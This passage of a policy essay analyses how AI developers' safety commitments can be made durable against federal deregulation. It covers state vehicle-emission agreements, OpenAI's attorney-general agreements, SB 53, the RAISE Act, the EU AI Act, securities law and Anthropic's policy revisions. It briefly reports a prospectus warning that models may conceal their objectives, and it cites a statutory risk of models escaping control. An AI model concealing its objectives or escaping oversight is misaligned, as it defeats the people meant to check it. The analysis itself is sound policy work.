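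In return, the manufacturers promised to meet California's truck rules inside the state, "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation challenging the waivers or authorizations". The promise applied even if a court found that CARB had no authority to make the rules. One of the rules required every new medium or heavy truck sold in California to be emission-free from model year 2036. The parties fixed that rule "as it existed on April 28, 2023". OpenAI may likewise have referred to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as it stood on a particular date.

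A PACCAR executive praised the agreement for providing "regulatory certainty". But Judge Dena Coggins later noted in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025) that the agreement had no penalties and named no court.

The timing of each side's duties also favored the manufacturers. CARB's *Clean Truck Partnership Commitments* (2024) lists ten tasks for the state. By that December CARB had finished, or at least held a workshop on, nine of them, while the manufacturers' most expensive duty was still more than a decade away. Schelling's advice to divide a large exchange into small installments would have helped here, because California had little left to withhold when the manufacturers' incentives changed. In the car deal, California's main concession was to hold off enforcing its standards, and it could enforce them if the contract ended.

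### The federal action of 2025

In February and March 2025, the EPA sent Congress the waivers that allowed three of California's programs, two for trucks and one mainly for cars. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority, after which the agency may not reissue it in much the same form. The EPA had written in each waiver that the waiver was not a rule and that the Act didn't apply, and the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, agreed. Congress canceled all three anyway, and Trump signed the resolutions on June 12. California and ten other states sued within hours.

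Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies the same day to keep working with manufacturers under the Partnership, and to favor companies that still complied with it for contracts and incentives. On August 7 the Justice Department wrote to Daimler, Volvo and International that the Partnership was illegal and that they must "immediately cease and desist" complying with it. The department accused California of disguising regulation as an agreement. It did not say what would happen to a company that kept complying.

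The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied pressure through antitrust law by investigating the Partnership, whose four largest truck makers it says control up to 99% of the American heavy-truck market. On August 10 all four told the commission in writing that the deal had become unenforceable on June 12 and that each would decide independently what to sell. Two days later the agency closed its investigation (FTC, *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation*, 2025). The companies had also promised not to enter another such agreement, according to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador, 2025).

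Like California, the federal government obtained written promises from the same companies, backed by duties to report, and the new promises canceled the old ones. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the FTC also warned other companies that a state's involvement may not protect them from antitrust law.

### The manufacturers' lawsuit

On August 11 the four companies sued CARB and Newsom in federal court. The Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board* quotes them as saying they had been "caught in the crossfire" between two governments. A company can owe up to $48,788 for each truck it sells in California without the state's approval. The Justice Department joined the case on the companies' side. Cummins did not join the suit, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

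In late August, CARB announced that manufacturers could sell trucks in California that met only federal standards, though it reserved the right to enforce its own rules later if it won in court. That gave the state a good argument that nobody was being harmed. CARB weakened that argument on October 27, four days before the hearing, when it sued the manufacturers for breach of contract and asked a state court to order them to carry out the agreement.

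On October 31 Coggins temporarily barred California from enforcing the Partnership. She found that the state's lawsuit had made a speculative harm concrete. CARB was also trying to enforce at least one rule that had never had a waiver, the 2036 requirement, for which the state had withdrawn its waiver request in January 2025. Coggins refused to block the regulations themselves because CARB wasn't enforcing them at the time.

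Her order is preliminary. She found "serious questions" about whether federal law overrides the Partnership but did not settle them. Both sides have since asked for a final judgment, and California filed its main arguments in June 2026. The court appears not to have issued a final ruling by early December.

The order stops California from suing, but it doesn't stop anyone from building cleaner trucks. A manufacturer could have kept its word at the risk of a dispute with the Justice Department, but the four companies wanted to be released. A second government's penalty is supposed to survive a relaxation of federal rules, but here the agreement never specified one, and the injunction left almost no chance of collecting any.

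### Differences between the two deals

| | Car agreements | Clean Truck Partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Five companies, each with its own contract | Several manufacturers and their trade association in one document |
| Timing | 2019 and 2020, while federal rules were loosening | 2023, while federal officials supported California |
| Promise | Emission targets written into the contract, for all US sales | Compliance with California's own rules, for sales in California |
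| Remedy | A plan or payment to offset the pollution, then a state court | None stated |
| Exit | Listed events, or both signatures | Four companies renounced it in letters to the FTC |
| Antitrust inquiry | Closed without action | Closed after the companies renounced the deal |

The timing probably mattered most. The car companies already knew when they signed that rivals would face looser rules, so they had knowingly accepted that disadvantage. The truck makers expected to have to follow most of California's rules anyway, so their promise added little burden when they made it but much more once those rules were gone.

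The wording of the contracts mattered too. BMW's contract set its own targets, but the truck makers promised to obey specific state regulations even if federal law displaced them. The Justice Department could therefore easily describe their contract as the same regulations in another form. BMW might have faced a similar argument if Trump had won in 2020, since California offered to hold back the same standards that the EPA said the state could no longer enforce. A contract with its own targets is safer than one that adopts a regulation, but it could still be challenged.

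### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI has made safety promises to two U.S. states on a different legal basis. It began in 2015 as a charity, registered in Delaware and based in San Francisco, and later added a business that could raise money from investors. On October 28, 2025, it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the corporation and a stake of about 26%.

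State attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the public, and they can sue if a charity gives away its assets or abandons its purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could therefore have gone to court to try to block the change. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. These terms bear most directly on safety:

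- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can demand safeguards and can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The chair of that committee may not sit on the company's board.
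- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who are not also directors of the company.
- Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes to how OpenAI is governed.

The two attorneys general are the main enforcers, since customers and members of the public generally can't sue over how a charity is run. Bonta can rely on a signed agreement, while Jennings would more likely argue that OpenAI had departed from the terms on which she chose not to object. Either could ask a judge to remove the Foundation's directors or order them to act, which is a much stronger remedy than OpenAI has against the Pentagon.

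Neither official announced an end date for the safety terms. A charity's duty to use its assets for its stated purpose doesn't expire, so the states' authority should last as long as the Foundation controls the company. The terms are less permanent, because an attorney general can agree to change them.

These terms specify who decides and what they may consider, but not a test that a model must pass or a use that OpenAI must refuse. If the committee reviews a dangerous model and approves it in good faith, OpenAI has kept its promise. In February 2026, four months after the agreements, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" language, and none of the terms above clearly prevented it. BMW's contract is far easier to check, since anyone with the data can compare 178 grams with the actual figure.

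The committee's independence also has limits. When the agreements took effect, the committee's chair was the only member of the Foundation's board who was not also a director of the company. The agreements require a second such member by October 2026. This is one of the few terms with a date, and an attorney general could check it by comparing the membership lists of the two boards.

Few other developers can copy this arrangement exactly, because Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic aren't controlled by charities. A state would need a different reason to sign with them, such as settling a real legal dispute, as California and BMW did.

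### Whether Washington can override the states

The truck case shows how a federal government can defeat a promise to a state. OpenAI's agreements are less exposed because they rest on charity and corporate law, which states have long controlled and which isn't specific to AI. Trump's December 2025 order targeted state AI laws, and even a federal statute that displaced those laws would not obviously limit a state's power to supervise a charity.

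The protection would weaken if an attorney general used that power to dictate technical details. If Bonta demanded that OpenAI run a particular test before every release, for example, federal lawyers could argue, as they did about trucks, that the agreement was really a form of state regulation. The vagueness of OpenAI's terms is therefore partly an advantage. A developer that wants precise duties should volunteer them itself and have the state agree only to enforce them.

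States can also fight federal action in court. In June 2026 the EPA relabeled four older California waivers as rules, which would have opened them to the same treatment in Congress. On September 2 a federal judge in Washington ordered the EPA to restore the previous position while the case continues, as the California Attorney General (2026) announced. But a developer can't count on its state winning, and the truck makers' promise has already had no enforcer for more than a year.

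### Whether the state will keep its side

A second government can change its policy as easily as the first. Voters in Delaware and California elect an attorney general every four years, and a successor who wanted a large employer to stay in the state might enforce the terms leniently. CARB and BMW could have ended their contract at any time by signed agreement, even if the public objected.

Adding more governments helps only if the contract gives each one the right to enforce it. BMW's contract involved fourteen states, but thirteen of them had only written letters. Any of the thirteen could have given BMW a way out by withdrawing its letter, which might have taken only one new governor. A developer that wants its promise to last should let each state enforce it separately, so that the promise survives as long as one state is still willing to enforce it.

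### Promises that serve the state's other aims

A state that can block a company's plans may ask for things that have little to do with safety. OpenAI assured Bonta that it would remain in California, which helps the state's economy but doesn't make a model safer. California also got the car and truck companies to promise not to challenge its rules in court. According to PBS SoCal's *California and Manufacturers Strike Deal Over Zero-Emission Trucks*, Steven Cliff, the head of CARB, said it was "great to have them not suing", though he considered the emission cuts more important.

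The truck makers later argued that the agreement violated their freedom of speech. Coggins didn't need to decide that question because she had already blocked the deal on other grounds. Still, a promise to stay silent protects the state more than the public, and it gives opponents another reason to call an agreement coerced.

An AI developer should leave out any clause that would stop it from criticizing a state's AI laws or suing over them. If it keeps that freedom while promising to run its safety tests, federal officials will find it harder to claim that the state forced the promise on it. The tests would also continue if the developer sued and won, as long as the contract describes them without referring to the law.

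## Laws that make a company's published policy binding

A legislature can bind a developer without its consent, whereas California needed the vehicle makers' signatures before it could hold them to an agreement. The legislature can require every large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer still chooses most of the promises, but it becomes illegal to break them once they are published. California and New York have passed such laws, and the European Union gets a similar result less directly.

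### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping control.

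The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects unreleased weights. The law doesn't set a minimum strength for any safeguard. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part in them.

SB 53 still constrains a developer whose framework is vague. It separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. It also protects safety staff who report violations to the state, which matters because outsiders can rarely see whether a company has followed its own procedures.

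Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation. The California Legislature cut that maximum from $10 million while considering the bill. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the company was taking in $1 million about every eight minutes. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, and a long breach might bring several penalties, but the legal term in the keep-or-break condition is still tiny for a company of that size. SB 53 probably works mainly through reputation, because a court's finding that a developer broke its own safety rules would be hard to explain to customers.

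A developer may change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If version 2 of the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework in February 2026, the company could still have dropped the pause commitment, because it published the new version with its reasons.

The 30-day deadline also leaves a gap. A developer could loosen a rule on March 1, release a model on March 2 and publish its reasons at the end of the month. The attorney general could argue that the old framework applied until the new one was public, but the statute doesn't settle this. A developer can close the gap by stating in its framework that no change takes effect before it is published.

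### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws, according to the National Law Review. She had already agreed with legislators to revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

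A developer can largely use one framework for both states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and model reports as identical. The states differ more in who administers the law. New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules, so officials could tighten or relax some duties without another vote in the legislature. The department and the attorney general will share enforcement, according to Davis Polk.

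The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while other developers have to demonstrate it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

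Under the code, a developer's framework must define risk tiers, including at least one for abilities that no current model has. The developer must send the full framework to the EU's AI Office, but has to publish only a summary, and only if doing so helps to assess or reduce risk. The European public may therefore see less of a framework than the public in California does, even though European regulators see more.

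| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What the public gets | The framework, plus a report on each new model | The same | A summary, where needed |
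| Changing the framework | Publish the text and reasons within 30 days | Much the same | Send the new text to the AI Office within five business days |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | From two days, depending on severity |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Financial regulator and attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

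At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would have about $67 billion in annual revenue, so a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. European law is therefore much more useful to a developer that wants its promise to be legally enforceable, provided that the Commission is willing to use these powers.

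### A complaint about one ambiguous sentence

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project interpreted OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level to keep a model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It called its wording ambiguous and said it had complied with the law.

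California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating, and there appears to have been no public enforcement action by early December. New York's law isn't in force yet, and the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models.

The complaint shows how much can depend on one sentence once a framework has legal force. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its own framework could still be liable for not following it. But a court would first have to decide what the framework meant. It is unclear whether judges would interpret an ambiguous framework against the developer that wrote it, as they often do with contracts, or in the developer's favor, as they often do for defendants under penalty laws.

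### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

Besides its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet its legal obligations, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic lists the two policies side by side on its transparency page and describes the RSP as voluntary in version 3.4 of that policy.

There are good reasons not to make every sentence of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) legally enforceable. The RSP contains recommendations for other companies, as well as forecasts and goals that Anthropic may miss. If every sentence could lead to a penalty, the company's lawyers would probably remove the most ambitious ones. Anthropic also revises the RSP often, which would be more awkward if a statute required a formal justification for each material change.

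However, if a promise appears only in Anthropic's RSP, California probably cannot enforce it as part of the company's framework. A customer who has heard that the law requires Anthropic to follow its safety policy may well think this means the RSP rather than the framework.

The separation may not be complete, however. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and much of the RSP fits that description. The attorney general could argue that a company can't escape the duty to comply by labeling a second document differently. Anthropic would answer that the law refers to the framework a company publishes to satisfy the statute. Even if Anthropic won, the ban on misleading statements would still apply to its statements in the RSP about managing catastrophic risk.

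### Whether the laws encourage weaker promises

A law that punishes companies only for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are easy to follow. Suppose one developer promises to have two outside laboratories test every new model, and its rival promises only to "consider" outside testing. If both skip the tests, only the first developer has broken the law.

There is little evidence so far that this has happened. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it had already moved its legal duties into a separate document and gave several reasons unrelated to the statute. A $1 million penalty is also a weak motive for rewriting a policy.

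The incentive would grow if legislators raised the penalties without also setting a minimum. One remedy is to have an outsider judge the framework. In July 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a federal bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill's top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Licensed outside reviewers would assess whether such a company's framework is adequate (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Frontier Act*), so a promise to "consider" testing might fail.

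Developers have mostly preferred to write their own duties. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Anthropic did become more favorable to SB 1047 after it was amended. Anthropic's own proposal for legislation has the same basic design as SB 53, in which companies write a framework and the law makes them follow it.

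### Deception under consumer-protection law

Long before these statutes, a company could get into legal trouble for saying one thing about its conduct and doing another. The FTC, which investigated the truck makers' agreement, can act against deception in almost any industry. Under its long-standing test, it must show that:

1. The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead.
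2. Consumers who took the claim that way were acting reasonably.
3. The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they chose or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. That makes it easier to challenge a developer whose managers believed their engineers were running the promised tests.

A privacy case shows how this applies when a company changes its policy. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, promised not to rent out customers' personal details without their consent. It rented them out anyway, then rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. In a 2004 settlement, the company gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed not to make such changes retroactively without customers' consent.

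By the same reasoning, a developer could drop a safety promise for future customers but might get into trouble for dropping it in the middle of a subscription that people had bought because of it. It would be difficult to show that the promise was material, because most people probably don't choose a chatbot for its developer's policy on biological weapons. A hospital that asked for the policy before signing could give much better evidence, though its lawyers might prefer to sue over the contract.

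The FTC's leaders choose which cases to bring, so they could easily bring none of this kind if federal policy became more relaxed. States have their own deception laws. In California, the attorney general and local prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and each sale might count as a violation. People who lost money because of the deception can also sue, but members of the public who were only put in danger usually can't.

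### Misstatements under securities law

A developer that sells shares to the public has further duties. Its investors can bring two main kinds of claim over a false safety statement, one much easier to win than the other.

| | Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 | Rule 10b-5, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement for a share offering, as it stood when it took effect | Any public statement connected with buying or selling the shares |
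| What the investor must prove | A materially false or misleading statement, and ownership of shares from that offering | A materially false or misleading statement, intent or recklessness, reliance, a loss, and that the falsehood caused the loss |
| Time limit | One year from discovery and three years from the offering | Two years from discovery and five years from the violation |

Under Section 11, a company can be liable for an honest mistake in its prospectus. Suppose an investor buys a share at $50 in the offering, and it falls to $30 after the public learns that the company had not run its promised safety tests. The investor can claim $20. If the company proves that $10 of the fall came from a general drop in technology stocks, it owes only the other $10. On 200 million shares, that would be $2 billion. Liability on this scale could make a lawyer worry more about a safety claim in a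 prospectus than about SB 53.

In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 workers. Investors sued over the company's statements about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. They had a claim only because the share price fell after the disaster, which gave them losses to recover.

### A false fact and an abandoned intention

Securities and deception cases often depend on whether a company misdescribed the present or changed its mind about the future. "We test every model before release" is a statement of fact that internal records can disprove. "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind" mainly describes the company's intentions. If its managers meant it when they said it, it doesn't become false because they later choose differently. An investor would need evidence that the managers had already decided not to pause, or had no plan for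 doing so, when they made the statement.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. A developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" without disclosing that its security team concluded the opposite could be liable, even if the chief executive sincerely disagrees with the team.

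Anthropic's share offering gives examples of each. The 2023 pause commitment looks like an abandoned intention. Anthropic publicly withdrew it nine months before its shares began trading, so buyers in the offering could not plausibly claim to have relied on it.

The prospectus's statements about the RSP threshold for automated research were closer to present facts. Zinner compared three versions. In the first, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed on October 26, Anthropic wrote, "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." Whether it had designated a model is a question of fact. Anthropic removed that line on November 10, when it disclosed its finding that it had met the threshold. It is a fact that Anthropic made this finding, though the forecasts behind it are closer to opinion. Congress has given companies a special defense for honest forecasts,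 but the defense doesn't apply to a first public offering.

A smaller edit may be more instructive. The October version warned that Anthropic might not notice a sharp acceleration in its research "until after it has occurred", and on November 2 Anthropic added that this had already happened. Companies can get into legal trouble for describing a problem as a possibility when it is already real. Facebook had warned investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data, and shareholders alleged that it already knew Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, let that claim go ahead. Whatever prompted Anthropic's edit, readers learned something about the company's ability to monitor its own progress that no version of the RSP had required it to disclose.

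### What the prospectus does for a safety promise

The law rewards a company for admitting weaknesses, and Anthropic admitted many in its IPO filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic also told investors its positions on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

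These warnings make it easier for Anthropic to keep a costly promise. The company also told investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it can't consider their financial interests alone. A shareholder who later complains that a safety delay reduced profits will have trouble claiming they weren't warned.

But disclosure also protects a company that drops a promise. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but leave most other measures for slowing development to the whole industry. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic would owe investors nothing for failing to show unilateral restraint, because it had told them not to count on it.

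Securities law therefore does more to stop a developer from misrepresenting its promises than to stop it from breaking them. The damages also go to shareholders, who may gain when the company drops an expensive safeguard. If the share price rises on the news, they have no loss to recover, even if the public is in greater danger.

### Efforts to displace the state laws

Trump's December 2025 order left SB 53 in force but gave federal lawyers a possible ground for challenging it. In the order, Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and most of SB 53's duties involve disclosure.

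That argument has some support from *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they handle hate speech and other contested subjects. California could reply that SB 53 makes companies disclose facts about a product's dangers, which governments have long required on labels and in safety reports. That reply seems stronger when a company must disclose a test result than when it must give its opinion about catastrophic risk. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have blocked either state's law.

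Attempts to get Congress to override the state laws have gone badly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that December supporters failed to get preemption into the annual defense bill. The White House published new recommendations for a federal law in March 2026, but Congress appears not to have passed one. After the November elections, a bill that removes state duties without creating federal ones will probably be harder to pass in the House.

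SB 53 handles a temporary federal rule better than the 2023 White House pledge or BMW's contract with California did. It doesn't apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", so if Congress preempted it and later repealed the federal statute, California's duties should apply again without a new vote. For incident reports, the state can accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict, but it must withdraw that acceptance if the standard no longer qualifies.

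The law is much weaker when the federal government demands something contrary to a developer's framework. It doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. If a framework promised a certain filter on every model, and a Pentagon contract required a version without it, the contract would prevail. The developer could still refuse to sign, but California couldn't penalize it for agreeing to remove the filter.

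In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the deadlines for general-purpose models in place, and the Commission's power to fine developers of those models began in August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A change of government in Washington can't repeal these rules, although American officials can press Europe to enforce them leniently.

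### A rule repealed and a rule left unenforced

A government can also relax a law by not enforcing it. On February 10, 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days and to review its existing ones. The 1977 Act forbids companies to bribe foreign officials. In April prosecutors dropped charges against two former executives of the technology company Cognizant, whom they had accused of authorizing a bribe in India. In June the department resumed enforcement under narrower guidelines, giving more attention to cartels and to bribes that caused American companies to lose business.

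A company that paid bribes after the February order still risked prosecution, because Congress had not changed the statute and prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge. They could charge a bribe paid in March 2025 until March 2030, more than a year after the next president takes office. They can often get extra time while they seek evidence abroad.

Other prosecutors were still at work. In March 2025 Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint task force on international bribery. In April California's attorney general reminded companies that a violation of the federal Act could also break the state's unfair competition law. Multinational companies had to consider all of these authorities, so many lawyers advised clients to keep their compliance programs running.

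By contrast, after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, no later president could punish a developer for having stopped sending test results once the order was gone. Repealing a statute usually leaves earlier violations punishable, but it also makes the same conduct lawful from then on.

In the keep-or-break condition, repealing a rule reduces the legal penalty for future conduct to zero, while pausing enforcement reduces only the chance of a case. The earlier invented example had a $200 million federal fine and a 20% chance of paying it. If the government stops enforcing the rule but a later administration might still sue, that chance might fall to 10%, which leaves an expected penalty of $20 million. Breaking the promise would then cost $90 million, compared with $70 million after a repeal. Keeping it would still cost $130 million, so breaking it would be cheaper in both cases. To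 make up the difference, the developer would need to post $40 million of extra security after a pause, or $60 million after a repeal.

SB 53 doesn't set a time limit for seeking penalties, and California's general limit for penalties owed to the state is one year. An attorney general who didn't want to enforce the law could let the deadline pass for most violations before the next election. A customer with a written contract governed by California law normally has four years to sue, so a developer that wants its framework to remain enforceable under such an attorney general should promise in its customer contracts to follow it.

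## Who may change a promise and who can check it

A customer contract that requires a developer to follow its own safety framework is only as strong as the framework, which the developer can usually rewrite alone. A developer that writes its own policy therefore has a third choice besides the two in the keep-or-break condition. It can change the policy first and then do what the old version ruled out. Because this isn't a breach, the developer pays no fine and forfeits no security.

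In the invented example, keeping a three-month delay at first cost the developer $100 million and breaking it would have cost $110 million, so the developer kept it. If openly amending the policy had cost only $30 million in reputation, the developer would have done that and released the model.

A waiting period would prevent most of this. If a weaker rule took effect only 90 days after publication, the developer would have to wait the three months anyway, so amending the rule would gain it almost nothing for that model. Kydland and Prescott similarly suggested at the end of their 1977 paper that new rules for economic policy might take effect only after two years.

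### The amendment rules

None of the three best-known scaling policies requires a waiting period before a change takes effect. Anthropic's has the most detailed procedure for making changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with a say in who sits on the board. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a change log.

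| Policy | Who approves a change | Notice before it takes effect | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The board, after consulting the Trust | None required | The new text and a list of differences |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Company leadership, usually on the advice of an internal safety group | None required | The new text |
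| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Not stated | None required | The new text |

Anthropic can also weaken some safeguards without amending anything. It promises either to keep the safeguards described in its risk reports or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It would generally do that in a later report, so the public could learn of a change half a year after it happens.

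### Anthropic's five versions in 2026

Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The table groups the main changes by how they affect the company's obligations.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February 24 | Dropped the general duty to pause; added regular risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on delay, stricter on reporting |
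| 3.1, April 2 | Specified that "doubling" means overall AI progress and not researchers' productivity; confirmed that the company may pause when no rule requires it | Mostly neutral |
| 3.2, April 29 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 26 | Reworded the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; changed when the company must report on a single model | Unclear from Anthropic's summary |
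| 3.4, July 8 | Narrowed the threshold for automated research; cut the number of staff who must see full risk reports; required the company to disclose redactions | Mostly looser |

The 3.1 change is neutral only for readers who had understood the old wording as Anthropic did. For anyone who had expected the duty to begin when researchers' productivity doubled, the change weakened the commitment, because doubling the pace of progress is harder.

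Version 3.0 was the largest change to Anthropic's policy and the hardest to follow. The company linked marked-up copies of versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 on its policy page, but not of version 3.0. Because version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, a marked-up copy might have been unreadable, but Anthropic could have listed every duty in version 2.2 and stated whether version 3.0 kept it.

A company that writes its own safety rules can relax them after breaking them. In 2024 Anthropic checked its own compliance and found that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after a three-month deadline. It disclosed this, along with some weaknesses in the tests, and then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. That may well be true, but the company that missed the deadline shouldn't be the one to decide whether to extend it.

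### The bodies meant to resist pressure

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given some power over the company to people who are supposed to care about more than profit. Both are public benefit corporations, and each is also subject to control by another body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation at OpenAI.

| | Public benefit corporation | Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee |
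|---|---|---|---|
| What it can block | Anything the directors can, but the law requires no particular safeguard | Certain risk reports; otherwise it acts through the directors it elects | The release of a model; it can also replace the company's directors |
| Who can remove its members | Whoever elects the directors | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | The Foundation's board, or a court if an attorney general asks |
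| Who can sue | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The company, and large long-term shareholders | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| What a share offering changes | Far more shareholders can sue | Shareholders who could override the Trust may now be strangers to the mission | The Foundation's stake shrinks, but not its right to appoint directors |

Under Delaware law, shareholders need 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares to sue over how its directors balance profit and purpose. Once the shares trade on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company worth $500 billion, listing therefore lowers the minimum from $10 billion to $2 million. This makes a lawsuit much more likely but not much easier to win, because directors are protected if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that some sensible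 person might approve. People whom a model might harm can't sue on this ground unless they own shares.

The Trust's main power is electing directors. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, trustees elect a share of the board that grows to a majority, have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. How easily shareholders could do this after the November 2026 listing depends on how the company divided votes among its classes of shares.

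The scaling policy gives the Trust one real veto. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely because rivals would create much of the same risk anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. That is the argument a developer is most likely to use after the government relaxes its rules, so the veto covers the right case. But the board can amend the policy, including this veto, after only consulting the Trust. Changing "in consultation with" to "with the approval of" in the amendment rule would do more to make Anthropic's promises last than most of its 2026 revisions.

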